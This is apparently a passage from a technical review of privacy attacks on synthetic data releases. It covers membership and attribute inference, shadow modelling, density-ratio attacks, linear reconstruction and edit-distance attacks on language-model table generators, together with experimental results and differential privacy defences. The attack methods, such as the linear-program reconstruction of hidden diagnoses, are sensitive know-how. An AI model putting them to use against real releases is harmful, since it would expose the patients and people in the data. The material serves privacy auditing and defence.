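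An attacker would combine many traits. If the traits were independent, the attacker would need about 180 for the target's total effect to reach one standard deviation when the other patients are unknown, and 90 when they are all known. With 10,000 rows, the attacker would need 99 when the others are unknown and nine when they are all known. Labelled overlap therefore helps the attacker much more against a large release, where little sampling noise remains and the unknown patients are the main obstacle.

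Knowing the other training records also matters more when the target is unusual. If the generator again reproduces only the number of patients like Ben, an attacker who knows just the population can reach an advantage of 0.34 with 1,000 synthetic rows. Knowing the other 999 patients as well raises the advantage to 0.42 on average, and to 0.63 when none of them resembles Ben.

For this attack, the attacker only needs to know how many of the 999 records belong to patients who resemble Ben, because the other records don't affect the count. Similarly, a member of a support group for a rare disorder may know every other local patient who has it and which of them took part in the study. That person knows perhaps two of the 1,000 training records, but can look for one more patient with the disorder as effectively as someone who knows 999.

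In shadow modelling, an attacker can use the reference records it knows were in the training data. An insurer that can identify 900 of the training patients puts all 900 in every practice set and draws only the other 99 at random. The practice files then vary less, so the classifier can detect a smaller effect from Ben's record.

### All-but-one knowledge

In the most extreme case of labelled overlap, the attacker knows every training record except one and only has to determine whether that record belongs to the target or to someone else. Houssiau and colleagues call this "exact" knowledge because the attacker has narrowed the training data down to two possible datasets.

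Differential privacy's limits on membership inference hold even against an attacker who knows all but one of the training records, because its guarantee is defined over pairs of datasets that differ in one record. The attacker can still be wrong, since they don't know the noise added during fitting or the random draw of synthetic rows. Knowing the other training records doesn't give them access to the generator's parameters.

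Houssiau and colleagues tested such an attacker on census records from England and Wales. They fixed 499 records, added either the target or one specific other person, and ran MST with ε = 10. After training on 1,000 practice files, the best attack had an AUC of 0.70 on 2,500 new ones, while Stadler and colleagues' method reached 0.63. Houssiau and colleagues chose this setting to look for faults in the privacy guarantee and did not present it as a likely attack.

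The attacker's extra knowledge may explain only part of the gap between this 0.70 and the AUC of 0.60 that Golob and colleagues obtained with a similar attack on MST at the same ε. Their test used 1,000 training records instead of 500, different data and randomly chosen targets. The risk also depends on which 499 records the attacker knows. As in Ben's case, the target is easier to detect if none of them is similar to it, so a test with one fixed set measures the risk only for that set.

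Assuming that the attacker knows all but one of the training records is still useful for setting an upper limit on attack success. With the same access to the generator, the best attacker who knows fewer training records cannot do better on average than the best attacker who knows all but one, who could ignore the extra records. A low success rate for one particular attack does not establish an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed.

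### Experiments with partly known training data

The first attacks on generative models included cases where the attacker's reference data contained some training records, labelled as such. *LOGAN* (Hayes, Melis and colleagues, 2017) attacked GANs that produced images. The attacker trained their own GAN on the target model's output and used its discriminator, the network that separates real images from generated ones, to score candidate images. The attacker then guessed that the highest-scoring candidates, as many as there were training images, were the training images. Accuracy was the share of those guesses that were correct.

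In some versions, the attacker also knew part of the training set and used those images as extra examples of what to look for. The attacker might have found them on social networks or in leaked files. In the strongest version, the attacker knew 30% of the training images and 30% of the other images, all correctly labelled.

| Images | No known images | 20% of training images known | 30% of both groups known | Random guessing |
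|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 40% | Nearly 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Objects | 37% | No improvement | 58% | 10% |
| Retinas | 22% | Not tested | 81% | 20% |

Hayes and colleagues conclude that even a little knowledge of this kind can greatly improve an attack. But the figures probably overstate the gain, because the attacker was trying to recover the full training set, including the images already known. The chance rates reported for a related test, 12% and 14%, match a count that excludes the known non-members but includes the known members.

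If the score for the strongest version of the attack included the known training images as correct guesses, the attacker found only about 43% of the unknown faces and 40% of the unknown objects. That is barely better than an attacker who knew nothing, who found 40% and 37%.

By the same calculation, the attacker found 73% of the unknown retinas, still far more than 22%. But this test has a different problem, because the model trained on the images that showed moderate to severe disease. These were 19.7% of the dataset, about the same as the rate for random guessing, so the non-members appear to have been the healthier eyes. An attacker with labelled examples of both groups could learn to recognise the disease without detecting a trace of any particular image.

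The attacker could also query the generator. Hayes and colleagues estimate that the attack needed 1.6 million generated images when the attacker knew none of the training images, and 480,000 when the attacker knew some. Knowing which reference records were in the training data can therefore reduce the number of samples an attacker needs, but 480,000 is still far more than most fixed releases contain.

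Knowing only non-members did not help the attacker in these experiments. A classifier trained to distinguish non-members from generated images did no better than chance. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute such failures to weak attacks, and DOMIAS later succeeded with reference data that also contained no training records.

*Aim High, Stay Private* (Ghasemizade, Dodds and colleagues, 2025), a more recent audit, synthesised data from a real health study. About 600 first-year students at the University of Vermont wore rings that measured their sleep and heart rate, and answered weekly surveys. The generator was AIM, a differentially private method based on marginals. The attacker held a random half of the real data and measured the distance from the target to the nearest synthetic row.

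Ghasemizade and colleagues attacked eight records, four from the ring data and four from the survey, all at ε = 10. Six attacks did about as well as random guessing, one did slightly better and one did worse. The researchers chose these records because they could match them between the two original tables. Such a match makes a record easy to re-identify in the real data without making it especially exposed in the synthetic data.

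The result is reassuring about this attack on these eight records, but it shows little about overlap between the reference data and the training data. The researchers write that they trained the generator on each full dataset, which would make every record in the attacker's 50% sample a training record. The sample could also have been a separate half, as in the census experiment by Houssiau and colleagues. The researchers who ran the attack do not say whether the attacker knew which records were training records, and they did not repeat it with reference data that contained no training records.

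The attack could not have gained much from the overlap, because the attacker used the known half to calibrate a distance threshold and the reported curves already cover every threshold. A stronger attacker would have put the known students in the practice sets, or subtracted their contribution from the counts in the synthetic file.

### Does knowing training records mean a breach has already happened?

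Van Breugel and colleagues exclude LOGAN's attacks with known training records from their comparison. They argue that knowing part of the training set implies an earlier privacy breach, which is outside the scope of their work. If the attacker stole the records, the people in them have indeed already lost their privacy, and the synthetic file did not cause that loss.

The attacker already has some of the training records, but the target is someone whose record is not among them. If thieves took 300 of a hospital's 1,000 training records, the other 700 patients could still lose their privacy, and the hospital would have more reason to be careful with its next release.

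Attackers can also learn training records without any breach. Patients know their own records and may know that the hospital used them for training. A clinic that contributed to a shared dataset keeps its own copies. Zhumagambetov and colleagues mention openly available subsets of private datasets, along with public records, social media and earlier leaks.

An attacker can use news reports to identify some of the training records. Zhumagambetov and colleagues recount how researchers compared 81 news stories about hospital patients against a Washington State patient dataset that had no names or addresses, and identified 35 patients exactly. If the state later published synthetic data generated from the same records, anyone who had repeated this work would already have 35 labelled training records.

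Most of these sources would help an attacker only a little with common traits. In the diabetes example with 1,000 synthetic rows, 50 patients who pooled their records would reduce the noise from 13.4 to 13.2, and a clinic that had supplied 250 records would reduce it to 12.5. Known records would help more if they resembled the target's. For example, a specialist clinic that had treated all but one of the patients with a rare disorder would know almost everything that matters about the last one.

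The objection is more convincing against an attacker who knows a random 30% of the training data, or all but one record. Ordinary sources rarely provide either, so tests that assume such knowledge are best treated as stress tests. But the objection doesn't justify assuming that the attacker's reference data contains no training records. A publisher can't control a clinic's copies or a patient's memory, just as it can't control what similar data others acquire. But it can estimate the possible overlap, because it knows who supplied its records and whether it has published any of them before.

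## Attacks with no reference data or with data from another population

Hospitals and banks often publish synthetic data because outsiders have nothing comparable, so an attacker may have no reference data, or only records of a different group of people. European data protection law judges anonymity by the means that someone is "reasonably likely" to use, so a publisher could argue that its data is anonymous because few attackers hold 10,000 similar patient records. Guépin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use synthetic records instead of real reference data.

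### Synthetic records in place of real ones

They ran a shadow-modelling attack in four scenarios, which differ in where the attacker gets the records for the practice sets. In all four, the attacker knows the target's record and can run the publisher's algorithm. The table gives the average accuracy of two versions of the attack. One uses the counts of matching rows from TAPAS, and the other feeds the rows directly into a neural network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

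| Scenario | Source of the practice records | Counting attack | Neural-network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | Real reference data | 77% | 72% |
| Black box | 20,000 rows drawn from the publisher's generator | 65.5% | 63.3% |
| Published | A new generator that the attacker fits to the published file | 62.8% | 60.2% |
| Upper bound | As in "black box", but from a generator fitted without the target | 85.8% | 81.2% |

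The experiments used the UK census and Adult datasets and two generators, synthpop and BayNet. Every training set and published file had 1,000 records. In the first scenario, the attacker held 50,000 other census records or 10,000 other Adult records. For each target, the attacker practised on 2,000 files, then attacked 100 new ones, half of which came from training sets that included the target.

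The counting attack's advantage falls from 0.54 with real reference data to 0.31 with query access and 0.26 with only the published file. Losing the reference data removes about half of the advantage, and losing query access as well reduces it only slightly further. But the ten targets in each dataset were the people whose records were furthest from their nearest neighbours, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the attack works on ordinary people.

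Testing this attack takes far more computing than carrying it out. A real attacker has only one published file to attack and needs 2,000 practice files. A tester with real reference data can reuse the same 2,000 practice files for all 100 test files, but a tester using synthetic records needs separate practice files for each test file and so has to fit 200,000 generators for one target.

### Double counting

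The attack does worse with synthetic practice records partly because of what Guépin and colleagues call double counting. If the target was in the training data, the synthetic records already carry traces of the target's record before the attacker adds it to any practice set.

Suppose 50 other patients in the hospital's training data share the target's age band and diagnosis, and the generator reproduces such counts exactly. Leaving chance variation aside, the attack then goes wrong as follows:

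1. The target was in the training data, so 51 training patients have this combination and the published file has 51 such rows.
2. The attacker fills the practice sets with synthetic records. Each set has 51 such records before the attacker adds anything.
3. The attacker adds the target to half of the sets, which brings their count to about 52. The classifier learns that 52 means "in" and 51 means "out".
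4. The published file has 51, so the classifier wrongly answers "out".

If the target was not in the training data, the practice counts are 50 and 51 and the published count is 50. The classifier again outputs "out", this time correctly. Since its output is the same in both cases, the attacker learns nothing. With real reference data, the practice counts would be 50 and 51 whether or not the target was in the training data, and a published count of 51 would indicate that the target was in it.

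Double counting also makes the practice files made with the target more like those made without it. Suppose only the target has a rare disorder. If the practice records are real and don't include the disorder, it appears in 63% of the files made with the target and in none of the others. If the practice records come from a generator trained on the target, the disorder appears in about 80% of the files made with the target and 47% of the others.

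However, the attacker in this example can still lean towards the correct answer. A practice file has exactly one case 27% of the time when the target is included and 20% of the time when the target is left out, so a single case in the published file is evidence for "in". This may be why the attack does better than guessing against isolated people, who have many rare combinations of values.

The "upper bound" scenario removes double counting artificially. Whenever the target was in the training data, the researchers fitted a second generator to the same data with the target replaced, and gave the attacker practice records from the second generator. A real attacker could not fit this generator without the other 999 training records. Otherwise, the publisher would have to fit it for the attacker and know which person the attacker was targeting.

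Synthetic records then work better than real ones, and Guépin and colleagues suggest that this may be because the synthetic records are more representative. This is probably because they come from a generator fitted to the other 999 training records, so the practice sets resemble this training set more than a typical sample of the population would. The attacker therefore gets some of the benefit of knowing those 999 records. The name "upper bound" is also too strong, since 85.8% is only what this attack achieved without double counting, and a better attack could exceed it.

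Guépin and colleagues suggest that the attacker could delete the synthetic records closest to the target before building the practice sets. They did not test this, and they warn that it could bias the sets. If 12 synthetic rows resemble Anna because 1.2% of real patients do, deleting them would leave the practice data without patients like her. No later attack appears to have solved the problem.

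### Reference data from a different population

Attackers who compare densities, as in DOMIAS, can replace reference data with a few published statistics. Van Breugel and colleagues tried this on the California housing data. Their attacker knew only the mean and standard deviation of the median income column, assumed that this column followed a bell curve, and treated every value in the other seven columns as equally common. Even this rough estimate of the population distribution made the attack more successful than using the synthetic data alone.

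They also tested reference data from the wrong population. In their example, a healthcare provider publishes synthetic records of diabetes patients, and the attacker holds records of patients with and without diabetes but cannot tell which are which. The attacker then misjudges how common a record is among real patients, and the size of the error varies from person to person.

Suppose half of the attacker's patients have diabetes. Carla is in the training data and her correct score would be 2, but records like hers are twice as common among people without diabetes. The attacker therefore overestimates how common her record is by a factor of 1.5, and her score falls to 1.33. David is not in the training data and should score 1. Records like his are ten times as common among people with diabetes, so the attacker underestimates how common his is. His score rises to 1.82, and the attacker wrongly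 suspects him rather than Carla. If 95% of the attacker's patients had diabetes, Carla would score 1.90 and David 1.05, so Carla would still rank higher.

The experiment used the heart-failure data and showed the same pattern. Van Breugel and colleagues increased the share of reference patients without diabetes from zero to 80%, and DOMIAS became less accurate as the share grew. With a small shift, DOMIAS lost very little accuracy and still did better than without reference data. They call these results preliminary and advise publishers to test with reference data from the same population as the training data, since that is the worst case.

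### Intensive-care records from other hospitals

Zhumagambetov and colleagues tested a more realistic mismatch. They trained four neural-network generators on intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Each stay had nine measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure, at ten-minute intervals over 48 hours. The attacker received 20,000 synthetic stays and, as reference data, either other stays from MIMIC-IV or 8,348 stays from eICU, a database from several other US hospitals.

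Zhumagambetov and colleagues report that the eICU records worked about as well as the MIMIC-IV ones. The table gives the AUC of DOMIAS with a kernel density estimate when the attacker used eICU data. For GHOSTS, the fourth generator, the table uses a version that post-processes its output.

| Training records | Diffusion-TS | KoVAE | HALO | GHOSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
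| 100 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 500 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The non-members in the test always came from MIMIC-IV, regardless of the attacker's reference data, so the attack could not succeed merely by telling the two databases apart. Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that an attacker doesn't need a leak from the hospital that published the data.

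This is good evidence that records from other hospitals can help an attacker, but the populations were not very different. The researchers chose eICU because its hospitals follow similar protocols and use similar software. Many of the results also couldn't have revealed a difference between the two sources. With 50 training records, Diffusion-TS produced records so close to its training data that almost any reference data would probably have been good enough. With 1,000, neither source helped. Only the few results between these extremes, such as KoVAE with 50 records, are useful for comparing the two sources.

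### How far the chance-level results reach

Every attack in the study did about as well as chance once the generator had more than 500 training records, with or without reference data. A few AUCs with eICU data were still 0.52 or 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Zhumagambetov and colleagues conclude that synthetic clinical data "can be regarded as anonymous" under conditions that a publisher can check. The result may not support such a broad conclusion, for several reasons.

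Some of the attacks would have missed even the worst possible leak. The researchers tested this by giving each attack the real training records in place of synthetic ones. Of the four attacks that used reference data, only the kernel version of DOMIAS detected the leak at the full training size of 21,057, with an AUC of 1.00. DOMIAS with a neural-network density estimate scored 0.50, a calibrated distance attack scored 0.53, and a classifier based on LOGAN failed with more than 250 records. The distance attacks without reference data did detect the copies, so the study still shows that the generators were not closely reproducing many of their training records.

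The AUC is also an average over everyone. If an attack identified 100 of 20,000 training patients with certainty and guessed about the rest, its AUC would be 0.5025, which rounds to 0.50. Van Breugel and colleagues warn that average scores can hide such attacks. Zhumagambetov and colleagues did not test the most isolated patients separately. They also measured true and false positives only at the median score, where the attacker labels half of the candidates as members.

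The set of attacks also left out shadow modelling and Gen-LRA, the attack by Ward and colleagues that looks for evidence spread over several synthetic rows. Ward and colleagues found no attack that works best on all generators and datasets, so other attacks could succeed where these failed. Most of the attacks on the time series also used a summary of 40 numbers per stay instead of the original 2,592, and that reduction could remove a trace of one patient.

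The figure of 500 records therefore applies to these generators, this database and these attacks. Guépin and colleagues used training sets twice as large, and their attack still identified isolated people 62.8% of the time without reference data. Zhumagambetov and colleagues themselves advise publishers to test each model, and they expect the safety margin to shrink as attacks improve.

### Strings that language models repeat

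Some generators repeat their training data so closely that an attacker needs neither reference data nor the algorithm. *When Tables Leak* tests this on language models that generate each table row as text. Its attack, LevAtt, converts the target's record to text and finds the synthetic row with the smallest edit distance from it. Edit distance is the minimum number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The smaller the distance, the more likely the target is to be a member.

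Edit distance can reveal copying that numerical distance misses. Suppose a patient's charges were 18342.75. A synthetic value of 18842.75 is 500 away as a number, but differs by only one character. A value of 18350.10 is much closer as a number, but differs by four characters.

In the first experiment, each model prompt contained 32, 64 or 128 real rows, which were the members, and requested the same number of new rows. Each of three models produced 315 synthetic files from 35 datasets.

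| Model | Average AUC, all files | Average AUC, 20 worst files | Members caught with no false alarms, 20 worst files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.97 | 64% |
| TabPFN-v2 | 0.58 | 0.97 | 57% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1% |

Picking the 20 worst files exaggerates the leak, because small tests vary a lot by chance. An attack that detected nothing would average about 0.61 in the best 20 of 315 tests, so the 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini is no evidence of a serious leak, but chance cannot explain the 0.97. On one dataset of baseball statistics, LevAtt perfectly separated the 128 rows in TabPFN-v2's prompt from the non-members, while attacks on the numerical values failed.

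The leak was smaller when the researchers fine-tuned models on whole datasets. LevAtt had an AUC between 0.59 and 0.70 on five datasets against RealTabFormer, which uses the small model GPT-2. It identified 17% to 35% of the training rows at a false positive rate of 10%. RealTabFormer has a safeguard against synthetic rows too close to training rows, but it measures numerical distance and so can overlook copied digits. LevAtt's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.51 against CTGAN and TVAE, which do not generate text.

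More published rows and longer numbers both made the attack stronger. When the researchers trained RealTabFormer on increasingly long random numbers, the AUC rose until the rows had about 100 digits. This suggests that a publisher should round long numbers and remove identifiers before fitting a language model, although the paper did not test that.

The researchers tested a defence that makes the model less likely to choose the most probable digit at each step. This lowered the AUC from as much as 0.79 to 0.55 with little damage to the data. But they strengthened the defence until LevAtt's performance fell below a chosen limit, so the result does not show that it would stop a different attack, or an attacker who knows about the defence. A differentially private generator with ε = 10 also defeated LevAtt, but prediction models trained on its output did no better than guessing.

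### People with records in several tables

Reference data are even harder to find when a publisher releases several linked tables. A hospital might publish separate tables of patients, their admissions and their test results. To compare these with the real population, an attacker would need another hospital's tables with the same links. In *Finding Connections*, Ward and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker has only the synthetic tables and a description of how they are linked.

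The MT-MIA attack treats each person as a small network of linked rows. The attacker trains a neural network on the synthetic tables to compress each artificial person's rows into a short list of numbers, and to reconstruct the main row and a summary of the linked ones from that list. The attacker then compresses the target's real rows the same way and measures the distance from the resulting list to that of the nearest artificial person.

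Ward and colleagues first demonstrate the idea on an invented database where every member has 100 transactions and every non-member has one. MT-MIA reaches an AUC of 0.999, while single-table attacks do no better than chance. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the example is extreme. It also isn't a fair membership test, because members and non-members come from different populations. Anyone with 100 transactions would look like a member, even if the generator never used their records.

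The main experiments avoid this problem by drawing members and non-members from the same data. Ward and colleagues trained three generators on 1,000 people from each of three databases: a Californian census, Airbnb users and airline customers. They compared MT-MIA with the best of three attacks that used only the main table.

| Generator | Database | AUC, single-table / MT-MIA | Members caught with no false alarms, single-table / MT-MIA |
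|---|---|---|---|
| ClavaDDPM | Census | 0.79 / 0.69 | 0% / 7% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airbnb | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0% / 1% |
| ClavaDDPM | Airline | 0.69 / 0.66 | 7% / 17% |
| RelDiff | Census | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0% / 15% |
| RelDiff | Airbnb | 0.57 / 0.62 | 0% / 3% |
| RelDiff | Airline | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0% / 0% |
| RealTabFormer | Census | 0.57 / 0.52 | 0% / 0% |
| RealTabFormer | Airbnb | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0% / 0% |
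| RealTabFormer | Airline | 0.54 / 0.51 | 1% / 1% |

MT-MIA had the lower AUC in six of the nine cases, but in three of those six it identified more members with no false positives. On RelDiff's census data, it identified about 150 of the 1,000 members and the single-table attacks identified none, yet a publisher who compared only AUCs would think MT-MIA was the weaker attack. MT-MIA found little leakage from RealTabFormer, probably because RealTabFormer reproduced the links between tables poorly.

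An attack with no false alarms in the test can still flag non-members. The threshold was the highest score among 1,000 non-members, so a new non-member would exceed it about once in 1,000 times. In a population of 100,000 with 1,000 members, the attack on RelDiff's census data would flag about 150 members and about 99 non-members. About 60% of the people flagged would be members, compared with 1% of the population.

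MT-MIA combines numbers that describe the main row with numbers that describe its linked rows, because an attacker with only the published tables cannot tell in advance which will work better. A better-informed attacker could probably identify more members. Against ClavaDDPM's census data, using only the linked-row numbers identified 18% of members without a false alarm in the best run, compared with 3% for the combined version. For the airline data, using only the main-row numbers worked best, identifying 36% compared with 16%.

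## When the attacker knows everything about a person except one value

An attacker can also have every training record but lack one column. Suppose the hospital once gave a research group its 1,000 patient records without the diagnoses, and now publishes a synthetic file, generated from the full records, that includes diagnoses. Someone in the group who wants to learn which patients had heart failure already knows who is in the training data and only has to infer the missing diagnoses.

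### Known columns instead of known people

*A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* (Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher, 2023) calls this attacker "partially informed". It splits the training data into a table X of known columns and one column y of secret values, each 0 or 1. The attacker has release-only access and knows all of X, including the target's row, but no value in y.

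A clinic that supplied 500 of the training records knows those 500 diagnoses but nothing about the other 500 patients. The partially informed attacker knows no diagnoses, but can count exactly how many patients are women over 80 or live in a given district. An attacker with all-but-one knowledge knows both the diagnoses and the other attributes of everyone except the target.

Annamalai and colleagues concede that knowing all of X is a strong assumption, but argue it can hold when an organisation publishes the same records more than once. Their example is a US survey of incomes and welfare programmes, which the Census Bureau publishes both as individual records and as a synthetic file that adds confidential tax data.

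### Turning counts into answers

A useful synthetic file has roughly the same counts as the training data, and the attack relies on this. For example, suppose a hospital has only four patients. The attacker knows each patient's district and sex, and wants to learn who had heart failure (1) and who did not (0).

| Patient | District | Sex | Heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma | North | Woman | e |
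| Frank | North | Man | f |
| George | South | Man | g |
| Henry | South | Man | h |

The published file has 1,000 rows. Of the 460 synthetic patients from the north, 437 (95%) have heart failure. Of the 750 synthetic men, 270 (36%) have it.

1. The attacker knows that two real patients live in the north, and so estimates that 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 of them have heart failure. For the three men, the estimate is 0.36 × 3 = 1.08.
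2. Each estimate gives a linear equation: e + f ≈ 1.9 and f + g + h ≈ 1.08.
3. The attacker looks for values between 0 and 1 that fit the equations as closely as possible. Since neither e nor f can exceed 1, both must be at least 0.9 for an exact fit. That leaves at most 0.18 for g and h together.
4. Rounding gives the answer: Emma and Frank had heart failure, and George and Henry did not.

Two counts are enough here because everyone in the north has the same diagnosis. If both counts had been 1, three solutions would fit: Frank alone, Emma and George, or Emma and Henry. George and Henry have the same district and sex, so the attacker would need counts based on another column, such as age, to tell them apart.

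With more patients, the attacker uses many overlapping groups and lets a computer find the best compromise. Let t(i) be the unknown value for patient i, and r(j) the estimated number of patients with heart failure in group j. The attacker solves

minimise Σ_j | r(j) − Σ_{i in group j} t(i) |, with every t(i) between 0 and 1

This is a linear program, a type of problem that existing software solves quickly. One attack took less than five minutes in almost all of the settings that Annamalai and colleagues timed.

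The attack used groups defined by values in two known columns, such as women in the north. With 1,000 records, this gave about 5,000 counts. Single-column groups gave about 100 counts, too few to determine 1,000 unknowns, so the attack failed. Three-column groups gave over 100,000 counts, but the groups were smaller and the counts less accurate, so the attack did no better than with two columns.

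The known columns also supply the real group sizes used in step 1. Taking the sizes from the synthetic file instead lowered the attack's accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an attacker can reconstruct nearly all of a database from the answers to counting questions about it, if the answers are numerous and accurate enough. That result helped motivate differential privacy.

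### What the linear attack recovered

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack with a game. In each round, they drew 1,000 records and picked a random target whose known values were unique. They replaced the target's secret value with a coin flip and fitted a generator. The attacker then received the synthetic file and the known columns, and guessed the coin flip. Blind guessing would be right half the time. They played 500 rounds in each setting.

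One dataset was a Californian census survey with 16 columns, where the secret value was a person's sex. The other recorded fire units' responses to emergency calls in San Francisco, and the secret was whether the unit provided advanced life support. The generators were BayNet, CTGAN and RAP, which adjusts a synthetic table until its counts match those in the training data. The table shows the share of correct guesses against RAP.

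| Synthetic rows | Census survey | Fire department |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 72% | 73% |
| 1,000,000 | 87% | 95% |

RAP is close to a worst case, because the researchers set it to match the same kind of counts that the attack uses. The attack also worked against BayNet, with an AUC above 0.75 on both datasets at a million rows. It did no better than guessing against CTGAN at any size, but CTGAN's counts were too inaccurate for most research.

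The attack exposed randomly chosen records, not only outliers, whenever the generator kept the counts accurate and the file was large. Stadler and colleagues had found almost no risk for randomly chosen people. The only restriction here was that no other record shared all of the target's known values, which is true of many ordinary people when 15 columns are known.

For a file as small as the hospital's, however, knowing everyone's other columns may add little. A simpler attack tries both possible values for the target's missing column and picks the one that puts the record closer to a synthetic row. It uses nobody else's data, yet it beat the linear attack at 1,000 and 10,000 rows. The linear attack was better only at 100,000 rows and above.

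Differential privacy stopped the linear attack even at ε = 10, a weak setting whose guarantee alone would have allowed an almost perfect attack. With a private version of RAP, the attack's accuracy on a million rows of census data fell from 87% to 49%.

Annamalai and colleagues also looked for a generator without differential privacy that kept every attack below 60% accuracy and errors in the counts below 20%, but found none. BayNet came closest, at 60.8% attack accuracy with 1,000 rows of census data. It could have met the criteria if the accuracy threshold had been slightly higher, and chance alone moves a result from 500 rounds by about two points.

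### Fourteen attacks on synthetic and de-identified tables

*SoK*, a 2026 study by Golob and colleagues, considers an attacker who knows some of the target's values but has no records of other people. The team had won a 2025 NIST exercise in attacking synthetic tables and de-identified tables, which contain real records after the publisher has removed or altered some of them.

The study classifies attacks on such tables by how they treat the hidden columns. Some guess each column separately. For example, the attacker trains a classifier on the synthetic rows to predict diagnosis from age, sex and district, and applies it to the target. Others use the links between hidden columns, in one of three ways:

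- They guess the columns in sequence and use each guess to help with the next.
- They guess all the columns separately and then adjust the guesses to fit one another.
- They draw all the hidden values together from a generative model, given the known ones.

CoBP-RA, the strongest attack on average, is of the second kind. It first estimates the probability of every hidden value with a random forest, a large set of decision trees. It then finds the 100 synthetic rows most similar to the target and checks which hidden values tend to occur together in them. If one income is highly probable for the target but two occupations are about equally probable, the attack shifts towards the occupation that tends to occur with that income in those rows.

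Golob and colleagues give more weight to rare values. Their score equals the attacker's accuracy among people with each value, averaged over the values. If 1% of patients have a disease, always guessing "no" is right for 99% of patients but scores 50%.

They ran 14 attacks on 13 ways of producing a table. The scores below are for the Adult census data. For the first column of scores, the attacker used CoBP-RA, knew six of a person's 15 values and had to guess the other nine. For the last two columns, the attacker knew everything except whether the person had a high income, and the scores are averages over three simpler attacks. The first test used 10,000 training records and the income test used 1,000.

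| Published table | Nine hidden values | Income, people in the training data | Income, other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common value | 10.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Cell suppression (de-identified) | 53.1 | 92.8 | 72.8 |
| Rank swapping (de-identified) | 26.7 | 81.4 | 68.3 |
| TabDDPM | 40.4 | 86.4 | 72.9 |
| synthpop | 30.7 | 73.7 | 72.1 |
| TVAE | 27.6 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| CTGAN | 24.9 | 51.2 | 50.7 |
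| MST, ε = 1 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 26.1 | 59.9 | 58.9 |

Cell suppression deletes the records of people with rare combinations of values and publishes everyone else's real record unchanged, so an attacker can often look up the target. Rank swapping exchanges some numbers between similar records and leaves the other columns unchanged. TabDDPM, a diffusion model, produces fully synthetic records, but they revealed nearly as much about income as the cell-suppressed data did.

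The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of attack. CoBP-RA averaged 28.2 over all the tables and a plain random forest averaged 26.5, but the random forest's score ranged from 16 to 52 depending on the table.

More training data made some methods harder to attack and others easier. When the training data from a diabetes survey grew from 1,000 to 100,000 records, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75 to 48, probably because each person then had less influence on the model. Its score against cell suppression rose from 59 to 87 because fewer combinations of values were rare enough to delete.

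For six differentially private generators, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score by 6 to 11 points on the Adult data, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −1 and +3 points. Golob and colleagues explain that beyond ε = 10 the noise is no longer the main obstacle, because these generators can only represent fairly simple patterns. This may not hold for other generators or datasets.

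The method also affected whether unusual people were at greater risk. TabDDPM exposed the most unusual tenth of people 3.4 times as much as the rest, while with synthpop there was no difference between the two groups.

The study also tested the linear attack on single yes-or-no columns, and it was not the best attack in any of the eight tests. One reason is that the targets kept their real values, so general patterns, such as the link between education and income, raised a classifier's score. But a nearest-neighbour attack also showed a larger gap between people inside and outside the training data than the linear attack did in all eight tests. This fits the earlier finding that the linear attack needs a very large file.

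### When a correct guess is only a general pattern

In the income test, the attacks on synthpop's file scored 73.7 for people in the training data and 72.1 for people who were not in it. Almost all of that success came from patterns that hold across the population. For example, Francis (2025) notes in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* that if 98% of construction workers are men, guessing "man" is usually right even without the target's record.

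*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) found that imputation, which means guessing the missing value without using the model, explained most earlier attacks on trained prediction models. On Texas hospital records, always guessing the most common ethnicity was right 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the best attack that could only query the model.

A similar dispute arose over the 2010 US census. John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported in 2019 that an attack on the published tables had correctly reconstructed the records of 46% of the population. As Francis recounts, two critics showed that assigning values at random from national statistics gave similar results. Abowd later reported success in guessing people's race and ethnicity, but Francis did better by assigning everyone the majority group of their census block. In 2023 the Bureau attacked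 only people outside their block's majority, and could infer the race and ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% accuracy. The objection was therefore right about the headline figures, but a small group did seem to be exposed.

One remedy is to randomise the secret value, as both Annamalai and colleagues and Houssiau and colleagues do. When a coin flip decides the value, an attacker who always guesses "man" for construction workers is right only half of the time. Any consistent success above 50% must come from the target's own record.

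The result does not measure how often a real attacker would be right, because real people usually follow the general pattern. The coin flip also makes some targets more unusual. For example, half of the construction workers in the test become women, and a generator may reproduce such rare records differently from typical ones. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to fit a new generator for every altered record.

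Comparing attacks on people in the training data with attacks on people outside it leaves the records unchanged and needs only one fitted generator. It also shows a difference between two files that would otherwise look similar. Attacks guessed outsiders' incomes about equally well from synthpop's file and from TabDDPM's. They did better on people in the training data, by 13.5 points with TabDDPM's file and 1.6 points with synthpop's.

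Like an AUC, this gap is an average, so it can be small even when the file seriously exposes a few people. If a general pattern already predicts the value correctly for 98% of people, the gap in plain accuracy cannot exceed two percentage points, even if the file reveals everyone's value.

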